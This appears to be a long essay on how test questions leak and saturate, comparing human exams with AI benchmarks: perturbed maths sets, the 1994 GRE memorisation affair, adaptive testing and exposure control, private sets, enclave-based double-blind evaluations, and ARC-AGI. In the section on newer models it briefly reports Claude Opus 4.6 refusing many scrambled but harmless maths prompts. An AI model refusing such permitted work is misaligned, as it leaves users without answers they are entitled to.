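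The statistics don't support such a strong conclusion. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that scores on 100 questions vary by chance anyway. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. Chance alone could therefore explain a spread of 12 or 15 points.

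The same analysis tested each model separately. Three of the 25 did significantly worse on the generated questions and one did significantly better, although the models taken together showed weak evidence of a general decline. Other models may also have been affected, because each original score came from only 100 questions. At a score of 85%, that gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the test would miss most drops of 3 or 4 points.

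The templates had also changed the difficulty by accident. In the example that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, the original problem has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template picks a total between 100 and 500 and a number of bouncy balls between 85 and 200, so it can't produce the original problem. Small models make more mistakes when they add larger numbers. In the ICLR Blogposts analysis, Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all the arithmetic right is 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall 5.9-point drop in score, though this template may not be typical of the hundred.

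*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) checked the whole set and found that the generated questions did contain larger numbers. The researchers reran 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows each template its own difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change, but for four of these it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers. They also varied the format of the worked examples in the prompt and found that the eight models failed for different reasons. Phi-2, for instance, no longer did significantly worse on the generated questions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers could find no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

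### Irrelevant clauses

The most widely quoted result from *GSM-Symbolic* came from questions with an extra clause that shouldn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model did worse on these questions, by as much as 65%, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis also found that all the drops were significant.

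*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the questions were at fault. Apple, where most of the original team worked, never released them, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses, which gave 945 usable questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. In one rejected clause, some of a basketball player's three-point baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which a sensible reader might well take into account.

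On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. On the filtered ones, Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o lost between 0 and 2 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o version tested was the one available when *GSM-Symbolic* came out. Model improvements therefore can't explain why its drop disappeared, so ambiguous questions probably caused much of the original drop for the stronger models.

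This result calls for caution because a language model used as a judge may reject the same clauses that mislead other language models, which would remove the failures along with the ambiguity. It is reassuring that the drops were still indistinguishable from zero with a second, more lenient judge, which kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. But errors such as leaving small kiwis out of the count are hard to blame entirely on ambiguity, since few adults would think that a small kiwi isn't a kiwi.

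The low acceptance rate also matters for anyone who wants language models to write test questions. Claude had examples to follow and instructions to avoid ambiguity, but about seven in eight of its clauses failed the stricter audit. An exam board that used a model this way would have less writing to do but much more checking.

### Small edits that change the method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made lookalike problems to test AI models. They had 12 PhD students write two edited versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of US high-school competition problems. The simple edit, usually a change of numbers, left the method of solution unchanged. The hard edit changed the wording about as little, but the original method no longer worked.

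In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The question is how likely the three are to be sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three present in a particular order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are now 720 possible ordered groups. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with the neighbours in either order, so 20 of these groups meet the condition and the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

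| Model | Original problems (%) | Simple edits (%) | Hard edits (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The simple edits exposed memorisation in some weaker models. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's official training set but only 5% of those from its test set. After the edits changed the numbers, it solved 7% of the same training problems and 8% of the test problems.

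The large drops on the hard edits are more difficult to interpret, because most of those problems are harder than the originals. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorised methods, but with so few answers the percentages are very rough. They also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could make it do worse on the hard edit, as lookalikes did with the GRE students.

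### Results on newer models

These scores are now mostly of historical interest. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) records a top score of 96.4% on a set of MATH problems. The company has stopped running new models on the benchmark because it is saturated, meaning the best models' scores are too close together to distinguish between them.

Rewording barely affects the stronger models either. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5's average score fell by 0.8 points when the wording of problems changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 0.2. The smallest model tested, with under two billion parameters, lost 9.6 points.

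Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, went further and scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or alternating the words of two different problems. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt included instructions for undoing the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept their accuracy, while open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. A scoring program that marks refusals as wrong would make the model look weak at mathematics.

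### Three levels of novelty

A generated question can have new numbers, a new structure or a new kind of problem. Each level rules out more ways of gaming the test than the one before, but the ways it rules out may differ between students and models.

| What is new | What it rules out for a student | What it rules out for a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers and names | Reciting a leaked answer | Reciting an answer from the training data |
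| Structure | Using a rehearsed method without reading the question properly | The same, unless training also covered the altered structure |
| Kind of problem | Relying on any method rehearsed for the test | Relying on familiar methods, if the problem really is new to the model |

Even when the numbers change, a test-taker can still learn a rule that works only for that template. This may not matter much for students, because a student who practises enough coat questions will probably learn percentages along the way. But a developer can generate a million questions from the same template and train a model on them, which may be part of the reason that templated benchmarks saturate no more slowly than others. The model could become excellent at coat questions without getting any better at working out the original price from the sale price.

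Changing a problem's structure tests for that weakness. This works well for students, who don't have time to prepare for every possible change. But a model's training data may already include the changed problem, since a similar-looking problem that needs a different method is often an ordinary problem in another textbook. Good performance on a hard edit therefore shows that the model chose the right method, but not that it had to work the method out.

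Exam boards rarely set a completely new kind of problem, because candidates could fairly complain that it wasn't in the syllabus. Models have no syllabus, so fairness is less of an obstacle, but it is much harder to show that a problem is new to them. A teacher knows roughly what a class has covered, but few people outside a developer can inspect a model's training data, and even the developer would struggle to search trillions of words for every problem that uses the same idea. Templates don't help, because a template can only produce the kind of problem its author already had in mind.

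## Secret question banks and controlled exposure

A testing body that can't afford to write new questions for every sitting can keep a secret bank of questions and draw a different selection for each candidate. This works only if candidates don't pool the questions they remember. In 1994 the coaching company Kaplan showed that a few people are enough to defeat it.

### The computerised GRE in 1994

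ETS introduced a computerised adaptive version of the GRE in November 1993. It gave the paper version four times a year with new questions each time, but ran the adaptive version almost every day and reused questions from one day to the next. Kaplan sent employees to take the test once each and remember what they could. Within a few weeks, 20 of them had collected 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). In an opinion on the lawsuit that followed, Chief Judge Motz put the number of employees at 22.

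Kaplan's employees could have collected the questions more efficiently if each had been assigned part of the test to memorise, but Kaplan's GRE director wanted to see what a few people could piece together by talking to their friends. Kaplan showed the questions to ETS but didn't distribute them. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, pointed out that coaching companies had a commercial reason to dislike the computer test. They could prepare candidates for the paper test with a few large classes a year, whereas a daily test meant more classes and more spending on computers. Whatever the company's motive, its employees had still managed to collect the questions.

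ETS staff had foreseen this a year before the launch, according to *ETS and Test Cheating*, which draws on documents from the lawsuit and was written by FairTest, a group critical of standardised tests. Two test developers wrote that groups of candidates might memorise parts of the bank and combine them. ETS nevertheless used a single bank from November 1993 to September 1994, and a second one for the next three months. Cole later admitted that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. She was also concerned by how much the Kaplan employees' tests had overlapped.

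ETS suspended the computer test for a week in December 1994 and then offered it less often for several months. It also promised more banks and hundreds of extra questions (*ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 1995). ETS sued Kaplan for copyright infringement, and Kaplan settled by paying $150,000 and agreeing not to memorise and reproduce ETS's questions again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*). Such an agreement may deter a company, but it would be hard to enforce against a group of friends.

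### How an adaptive test chooses questions

The overlap may seem surprising, since an adaptive test picks questions individually for each candidate. It comes from the way the software picks them, which relies on item response theory. This is a family of statistical models that relate a candidate's ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. The formula for estimating inflation from audit items belongs to the same family. The two-parameter version leaves out guessing:

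P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

As before, P is the chance of a right answer, θ is ability, β is difficulty and α is how sharply a question separates candidates. A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

After each answer, the software updates its estimate of θ and looks for the question that would do most to improve that estimate. The standard measure of this is the question's information:

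I = α² × P × (1 − P)

P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, so there is little point in asking a question that the candidate will almost certainly get right or wrong. Because α is squared, a question that separates candidates twice as sharply provides four times as much information. The table shows how much information four invented questions provide about candidates at three levels of ability.

| Question | α | β | Weak candidate (θ = −2) | Average candidate (θ = 0) | Strong candidate (θ = 1) |
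| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The software would give B to the average candidate, C to the strong one and A to the weak one. It wouldn't give D to any of them, although D may have cost just as much to write. A bank with many questions like D is smaller in practice than it looks.

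Preferring the best questions saves a lot of time. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so a standard error of 0.3 requires a total of about 11.1. For the average candidate, that takes 12 questions as informative as B, or 45 as informative as A.

But adaptive selection also means that the best questions become unreliable first. The software has no data on candidates when they sit down, so it typically treats them as average and starts them all on the same few questions. Candidates who give the same answers then get the same next question. As more people learn the most-used questions in advance, those questions become easier than their recorded difficulty, and the software overestimates the ability of anyone who gets them right.

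### Limiting how often each question appears

Item exposure is how often a question has appeared. The higher it is, the more likely candidates are to know the question in advance. The best-known way to limit exposure comes from J. B. Sympson and Rebecca Hetter, who worked on adaptive tests for the US military in the 1980s. In their method, when the software selects an often-selected question, it shows that question only some of the time and otherwise moves on to the next best one.

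The testing body chooses a maximum exposure rate, the largest share of candidates who should see any one question, such as 20%. It then simulates thousands of test takers to find out how often the software would select each question. If the software selects a question for 60% of them, it should show that question in only a third of those cases, to bring its exposure down to 20%. Questions selected for fewer than 20% of candidates need no limit. Because limiting some questions makes the software select others more often, the testing body repeats the simulation with the new limits and adjusts them until no question goes much above the maximum.

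The way the software chooses questions cannot change the average exposure rate, which is 10% if each candidate answers 30 questions from a bank of 300. Keeping every question's rate at or below 20% requires at least 150 questions in regular use.

Exposure control also makes tests longer or less precise. If half the questions have to be like A instead of B, an average candidate needs 18 questions rather than 12 for the same standard error. A question that only 20% of all candidates see could still appear in nearly every test taken by the strongest fifth, so a group of strong candidates could collect the hard questions almost as easily as they could without exposure control. Testing bodies can set a separate maximum exposure rate for each level of ability, but then they have to use the weaker questions even more.

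### How much of a bank a group can rebuild

Suppose 20 people take a test with 30 questions from a bank of 300, and each of them remembers a third of the questions they see. If a question appears in a fraction r of tests, the chance that at least one of them brings it back is

1 − (1 − r/3)²⁰

The result depends heavily on how evenly the software draws questions from the bank. The table compares three patterns of use. Its last two columns give the share of the whole bank that the group recovers and the share of the next candidate's 30 questions that the group has recovered.

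| How the software uses the bank | Overlap between two candidates' tests | Bank recovered | Next candidate's test recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control: 40 questions appear in 60% of tests, 60 in 10% and 200 in none | 50% | 23% | 89% |
| Maximum of 20%: 100 questions appear in 20% of tests, 100 in 10% and 100 in none | 17% | 41% | 66% |
| Even use: all 300 questions appear in 10% of tests | 10% | 49% | 49% |

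Without exposure control, the group recovers less than a quarter of the bank, but those questions make up nearly nine tenths of the next candidate's test. With exposure control, the group recovers more of the bank but benefits less. The share of a bank that has leaked can therefore be misleading about how much harm the leak does.

These numbers are invented, but the 50% overlap in the first row is the figure Kaplan claimed for someone who took the GRE twice in six months. ETS denied it and said its question banks were too large for students to have cheated by memorising earlier questions.

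Even if every question were used equally often, the next candidate would know about half the test. Before the Kaplan affair, an ETS test designer had written that "no amount of exposure control" could stop an organised group from memorising and sharing questions. Having more questions does help. If ETS had ten such banks and assigned candidates to them at random, the same 20 people would recover only about 6% of the next candidate's test. But ten banks require 3,000 questions, and a group of 200 people would raise the figure to 49%.

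Leaks from a secret question bank can also be unfair, because only candidates with the right friends or enough money benefit from them. FairTest reports that New York extended some of its question-disclosure rules to computerised tests, partly to give everyone equal access to old questions. Disclosing old questions is closer to Hanushek's open bank, and it requires either a very large bank or a steady supply of new questions.

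### Public, semi-private and private test sets

Benchmark creators keep questions secret mainly to prevent contamination. If a model can be downloaded, evaluators can test it on their own computers without showing the questions to anyone else. But most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, so evaluators have to send the questions there through an API, and the developers can read them.

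Testing a model exposes a secret question bank much faster than testing people does. A person sees 30 questions and forgets most of them, while a model usually gets the whole benchmark in one run, and the server can store a perfect copy. The evaluator normally keeps the answers, but a developer could pay people to work them out or use a stronger model. Stored prompts could also end up in a later training set by accident.

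The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, deals with the problem by dividing its tasks into three groups. In the first two versions, each task is a visual puzzle. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The foundation's testing policy specifies who can see which tasks.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | Use |
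| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Anyone | Research and development |
| Semi-private | ARC Prize, and the servers of the companies whose models it tests | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private | A very small number of trusted parties | Ranking entries in its competition |

ARC Prize acknowledges in its policy that semi-private tasks may leak to some extent over time. To slow this, it requires companies to agree not to keep any data from the test (zero data retention). It tests only selected models and doesn't let them search the web, since a search query could reveal a task to others. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

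ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so those scores may be inflated. If the semi-private scores start to catch up, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. But the gap also narrows when models get better at puzzles they haven't seen, and it has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, so the comparison is a weak way to detect leaks for the best models.

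The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that once a test's format is public, a developer can train a model on similar puzzles, even if the test's own puzzles stay secret.

### ARC Prize and Anthropic's data-retention rule

ARC Prize's safeguards conflicted with a safety rule in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a requirement to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements and customers couldn't opt out. Anthropic said it wouldn't train new models on the data, would log every time a person looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

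Anthropic wanted the data to detect misuse. It argued that it had to be able to look back at earlier requests, because someone planning a cyberattack might spread the work over many requests that each look harmless.

ARC Prize declined to run its official tests on those terms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over its private questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their secret prompts.

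ARC Prize had reasons to refuse even if it believed Anthropic would keep its promise. A leaked task can't be made secret again, and applying one rule to every company saves a small nonprofit from having to judge which ones to trust. But zero retention is also a promise, and an outside evaluator usually can't check that a company has deleted the data. The two arrangements differ only in how much risk they carry, since a stored copy gives more people more time to make a mistake.

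ARC Prize later listed scores for Fable 5, including 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic also changed its data retention policy after complaints from business customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that from September eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic planned to replace this with a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control. OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without retention a month earlier.

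### The double-blind pilot

An evaluator could avoid relying on promises by running the model on its own computers. But that requires the model's weights, the learned values that make it work, and developers guard these because anyone with a copy could use or sell the model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator unprotected weights of a frontier model just to keep a benchmark secret.

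In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of a third arrangement, in which the model answers the questions on a computer that neither the model's developer nor the evaluator can look into. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe it in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

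The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the test. AVERI, a research institute that works on independent AI auditing, tested the model with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, an AI safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

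The test ran in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read the contents. Each chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using secret numbers stored in it at the factory. Both sides check the fingerprint before sending anything, so they know the enclave is running the program they agreed on and not one that copies the questions.

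A model's code can contain trade secrets too, which makes it harder for the evaluator to check that the code won't send the questions elsewhere. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code, provided those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, but no functions that can send data out. At the end, the evaluator receives overall scores and the enclave shuts down.

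The pilot showed that organisations would trust this arrangement with material they wanted to protect. An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, had used only public material (OpenAI's old GPT-2 model and five rows of a public dataset). Getting Google's lawyers and security staff to agree to the pilot was probably as much of an achievement as the cryptography.

However, the guarantee assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker don't collude. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the cloud company stood to gain from seeing the questions. Google still couldn't have read them by itself unless the chips' secret numbers had leaked or the software had a flaw. Using a cloud company with no stake in the result would make the arrangement more convincing.

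The test also used a machine with a single graphics processor, and the largest models need many. An enclave doesn't guarantee that the model inside it is the one customers use, since the evaluator can't inspect the weights. The evaluator could, however, compare the model's answers to some harmless prompts with those from the public version. Finally, an enclave protects questions only during the test, so it can't help if they have already leaked or if the developer has trained the model on very similar ones.

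### Do private benchmarks last longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks and found that secrecy made no measurable difference to how saturated they were. They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best model and the fifth best with the gap that chance could produce:

S = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

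If the top five models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, S falls towards 0. The researchers called saturation high when S was at least 0.7 and very high when it was at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had at least high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

Those counts depend on an unusual calculation of the standard error, which treats each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. The researchers did this to stop the longest benchmarks from dominating. The standard error should shrink as a benchmark gets longer, and the benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands.

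On a benchmark with 1,000 questions, the best model might score 90% and the fifth best 86%. Treating the benchmark as if it had about 32 questions gives a standard error of 8 points and an S of 0.79, which is high saturation. Counting all 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 1.5 points and an S of almost 0. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the figure of 29.

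Age and length were the factors most consistently related to saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and longer ones less so, though the effect of length is partly built into the formula. Public and private benchmarks scored similarly on the index. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, and advise benchmark creators not to rely on it as a long-term defence.

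The advice is reasonable, but the comparison provides little support for it because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been among the 29 saturated ones, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The researchers compared index values, which uses more of the data than counting saturated benchmarks, but four private benchmarks are too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy.

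Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy works. A private test set is supposed to stop models from scoring well because they have seen the questions, but models can still saturate it by getting better at the task. Akhtar and colleagues themselves say that saturation is welcome when it reflects real mastery.

Akhtar and colleagues listed ARC-AGI, for example, among the benchmarks that had resisted saturation, but ten models on ARC Prize's results page now share the top score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Those tasks are only semi-private, so leaks might have contributed. Leaks are much less likely to have affected scores on the fully private set that ARC Prize uses in its competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives a winning score of 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner a year later scored 91.25% and that four teams passed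 85%.

The winning programs can run offline, so they don't need to send the tasks to anyone. Teams may have trained on the public tasks or learned something from repeated submissions, but they would still have had to solve puzzles they hadn't seen. This benchmark seems to be becoming less useful mostly because programs have learned to solve its puzzles. A better way to study secrecy would be to give the same models public and private questions of equal difficulty and measure the gap between their scores, as GSM1k did for arithmetic.

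### Adaptive tests for AI models

Sending a developer fewer of a benchmark's questions should reduce how much of it is exposed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) presents ATLAS, a method that applies item response theory to AI models. ATLAS starts with a question of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of the model's ability as answers come in, and chooses further questions based on how much information they provide. Each model answers between 30 and 500 questions, and within those limits the test stops once the standard error falls below a set threshold. The researchers check the results against estimates from the whole question bank.

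The main reason to give each model only some of the questions is to save money, since benchmarks can have thousands of questions and running a large model on all of them is expensive. Whether this also protects the bank depends on which questions the software chooses. If each model gets 50 questions from a bank of 5,000, a developer that has had 20 models tested could have been exposed to as few as 50 different questions or as many as 1,000, depending on how much the selections overlap.

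| How the evaluator tests each model | Bank the developer has seen | Next model's test the developer has seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 5,000 questions | 100% | 100% |
| 50 questions at random from the whole bank | 18% | 18% |
| 50 questions from the 200 most informative | 4% | Over 99% |

In the last row, the developer has already seen almost all of the next test, even though it has seen almost none of the bank. This is a risk because a developer's successive models are often similar in ability, so software that always picks the most informative questions will keep choosing from the same small group, and the 4,800 questions that stay secret won't affect the score.

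The Sympson-Hetter method would spread the exposure more evenly. AI evaluators also have an advantage over ETS, which couldn't tell which of its candidates were working together. An AI evaluator knows which developer owns each model, so it can record the questions that developer has received and never send them to it again. With 50 questions per test, a bank of 5,000 would last for 100 tests of one developer's models. In practice it would run out sooner, because later tests would have to use less informative questions and would need more of them for the same precision.

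## Transfer tasks and tests of learning during the test

A secret question stops working once candidates have seen it, or have seen enough similar ones to know what to expect. Test designers can try to avoid both problems with a transfer task, in which people use something they have learned in a setting unlike the one where they learned it. Studying past questions helps little if the new ones look nothing like them.

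### Near and far transfer

Psychologists call transfer near when the new setting resembles the old one, and far when it doesn't. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci pointed out that researchers used these words for very different things, since a setting can be familiar in one way and strange in another. They proposed six dimensions for comparing contexts. The examples here are for a pupil who learned percentages from questions about discounted coats.

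| Dimension | Near | Far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge domain | Another price question | The concentration of a chemical |
| Physical setting | The same classroom | A shop |
| Time | The same lesson | Years later |
| Purpose | Another school exercise | Deciding what to buy |
| Social setting | Alone both times | Alone, then with friends |
| Form | Written both times | Written, then spoken |

Barnett and Ceci also classified what people transfer by whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether researchers look for a change in speed, accuracy or approach, and how much the task demands of memory. Memory demands matter a lot in testing because carrying out a method that the examiner has named is much easier than noticing unprompted that the method applies.

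Gick and Holyoak measured that difference in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They gave students a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

About 10% of students normally find this solution. In the experiments, some students first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. The roads to it were mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so the general split the army into small groups that arrived by different roads at the same time. About 30% of students who had just read the story solved the tumour puzzle, and about 75% solved it when the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

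### Hard to coach, and hard to find

Coaches can teach the answer to the tumour puzzle in two minutes if they know it will be on the test. If they know only that the test will include some puzzle about converging forces, they have to teach the principle, preferably with several different examples, which is good teaching. This protection depends on examiners continuing to find new settings. An exam board that used a medical puzzle every year would soon be testing near transfer.

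But if the 75% figure is a fair estimate of how many students could use the story, 45 of every 75 such students, or 60%, would fail a test without the hint. They knew the story and could apply it, but didn't think of it. A low score on a transfer task is therefore weak evidence that someone lacks the knowledge. A single transfer task is also unreliable, since the result depends on whether a candidate happens to make the connection that day. A fairer test would need many tasks in many settings, and someone has to invent each task.

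Doubts about transfer are much older than this experiment. Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, trace them to Edward Thorndike, who challenged the belief that hard subjects such as Latin train the mind in general. In 1901, Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, with feedback, and then tested them on circles and triangles. The practice hardly helped. Nine decades later, the psychologist Douglas Detterman reviewed the research and concluded that transfer was rare and depended on how similar the two situations were.

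Sometimes earlier learning even makes people do worse. In experiments Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people who had practised a complicated way of measuring out water with jars kept using it on problems that had a simple solution.

### Sequestered problem solving

Bransford and Schwartz think much of this pessimism comes from how researchers test for transfer. In the usual experiment, people work on the final problem alone, with no books, no colleagues and no chance to try something and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz call this sequestered problem solving, after the practice of isolating a jury. Employers expect new staff to learn quickly from whatever is available, but not to know everything on arrival. Bransford and Schwartz therefore propose also testing people's preparation for future learning, meaning how well their earlier education helps them learn something new.

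In one of their studies, fifth-graders and college students wrote plans to save the bald eagle from extinction. Both groups did badly. None of the college students realised, for example, that eaglets can imprint on the people who feed them. Judging by these plans, the extra years of education had improved only the college students' spelling and writing.

The researchers also asked both groups what they would want to find out before making a plan. The fifth-graders mostly asked about individual eagles, for example how big they were and what they ate. The college students were much more likely to ask about ecosystems, predators and whether the original threats still existed. Those questions would presumably have led them to a better plan, but they couldn't look for the answers during the study.

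An earlier experiment by the same two researchers did include a learning stage. College students studied memory experiments in one of three ways, then predicted the results of a new experiment.

| First activity | Second activity | Predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarise a textbook chapter | Lecture | Much weaker than the best group |
| Look for patterns in simplified data | Lecture | Best |
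| Look for patterns in simplified data | Look for patterns again | Very poor |

Looking for patterns did little by itself, but it prepared students to learn from the lecture. A test given before the lecture would not have measured that benefit.

People can also improve quickly when they get a chance to correct themselves. In one study, middle-school pupils had to choose graphs and tables for solving a type of problem. Fewer than 40% of their choices were right at first, but over 80% were right after the pupils had one chance to try out their choices and revise them.

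### A lesson hidden in the test

Schwartz and Martin (2004), in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning*, included an opportunity to learn in the test itself. They taught ninth-graders to compare scores from different distributions. For example, Ann might score 80 in a class with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and Ben 75 in a class with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 5. Both are 10 points above average, but Ann is one standard deviation above and Ben is two, so Ben did better relative to his class.

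One group of students learned a graphical version of this method from their teacher and practised it. The other group received the same data and had to invent a method, though the researchers didn't expect them to find the right one.

All the students later took a test with a difficult transfer problem that required the standard calculation. Half of each group took a version that also included a worked example of that calculation, placed before the transfer problem as if it were an ordinary part of the test. This produced four combinations of teaching method and test.

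Students who had tried to invent a method did better on the transfer problem than those who had been taught one when both groups were given the worked example, but the groups did equally well without it. An ordinary test would have shown no difference, because the inventors had become better prepared to understand the worked example. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes this as the difference between what people transfer *in* to a situation, to help them learn, and what they transfer *out* of it as a finished solution.

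Later research doesn't consistently favour invention as a teaching method. TIE, a website for teachers at international schools, summarises work in which studying worked examples generally prepared students better than invention did, and in which students who failed to invent a suitable solution learned less. Researchers can only settle which method prepares students better by using tests that include something to learn.

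These tests measure learning only if the material is new to the test-taker. A student who already knows the standard calculation gains nothing from the worked example and solves the problem from memory. Material that is new to everyone is hard to find in statistics, and harder still when the test-taker is a language model. Designers can avoid this problem by inventing the material.

### The ARC-AGI series

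The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how many it already has. A system can learn from the example grids in each puzzle, as students could from the worked example in Schwartz and Martin's test.

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model literally learns during the test by adjusting its weights on each puzzle's examples before it answers. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

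The third version replaced puzzles with games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 25 of the 135 games are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural conventions (green doesn't mean "go"), and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

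The first level of each game is easy and lets the player discover the basic controls. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. A player who learns nothing from the first level will probably get stuck soon afterwards.

ARC Prize also tried to stop players from carrying a ready-made solution from one game to another. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. The public games are only a demonstration, and ARC Prize leaves scores on them off the official leaderboard. A program that replays recorded human moves gets 100% on the public games.

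To check that the games were playable, ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each game. A game qualified if at least two of the ten finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this criterion, so a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

### Scoring by the number of actions

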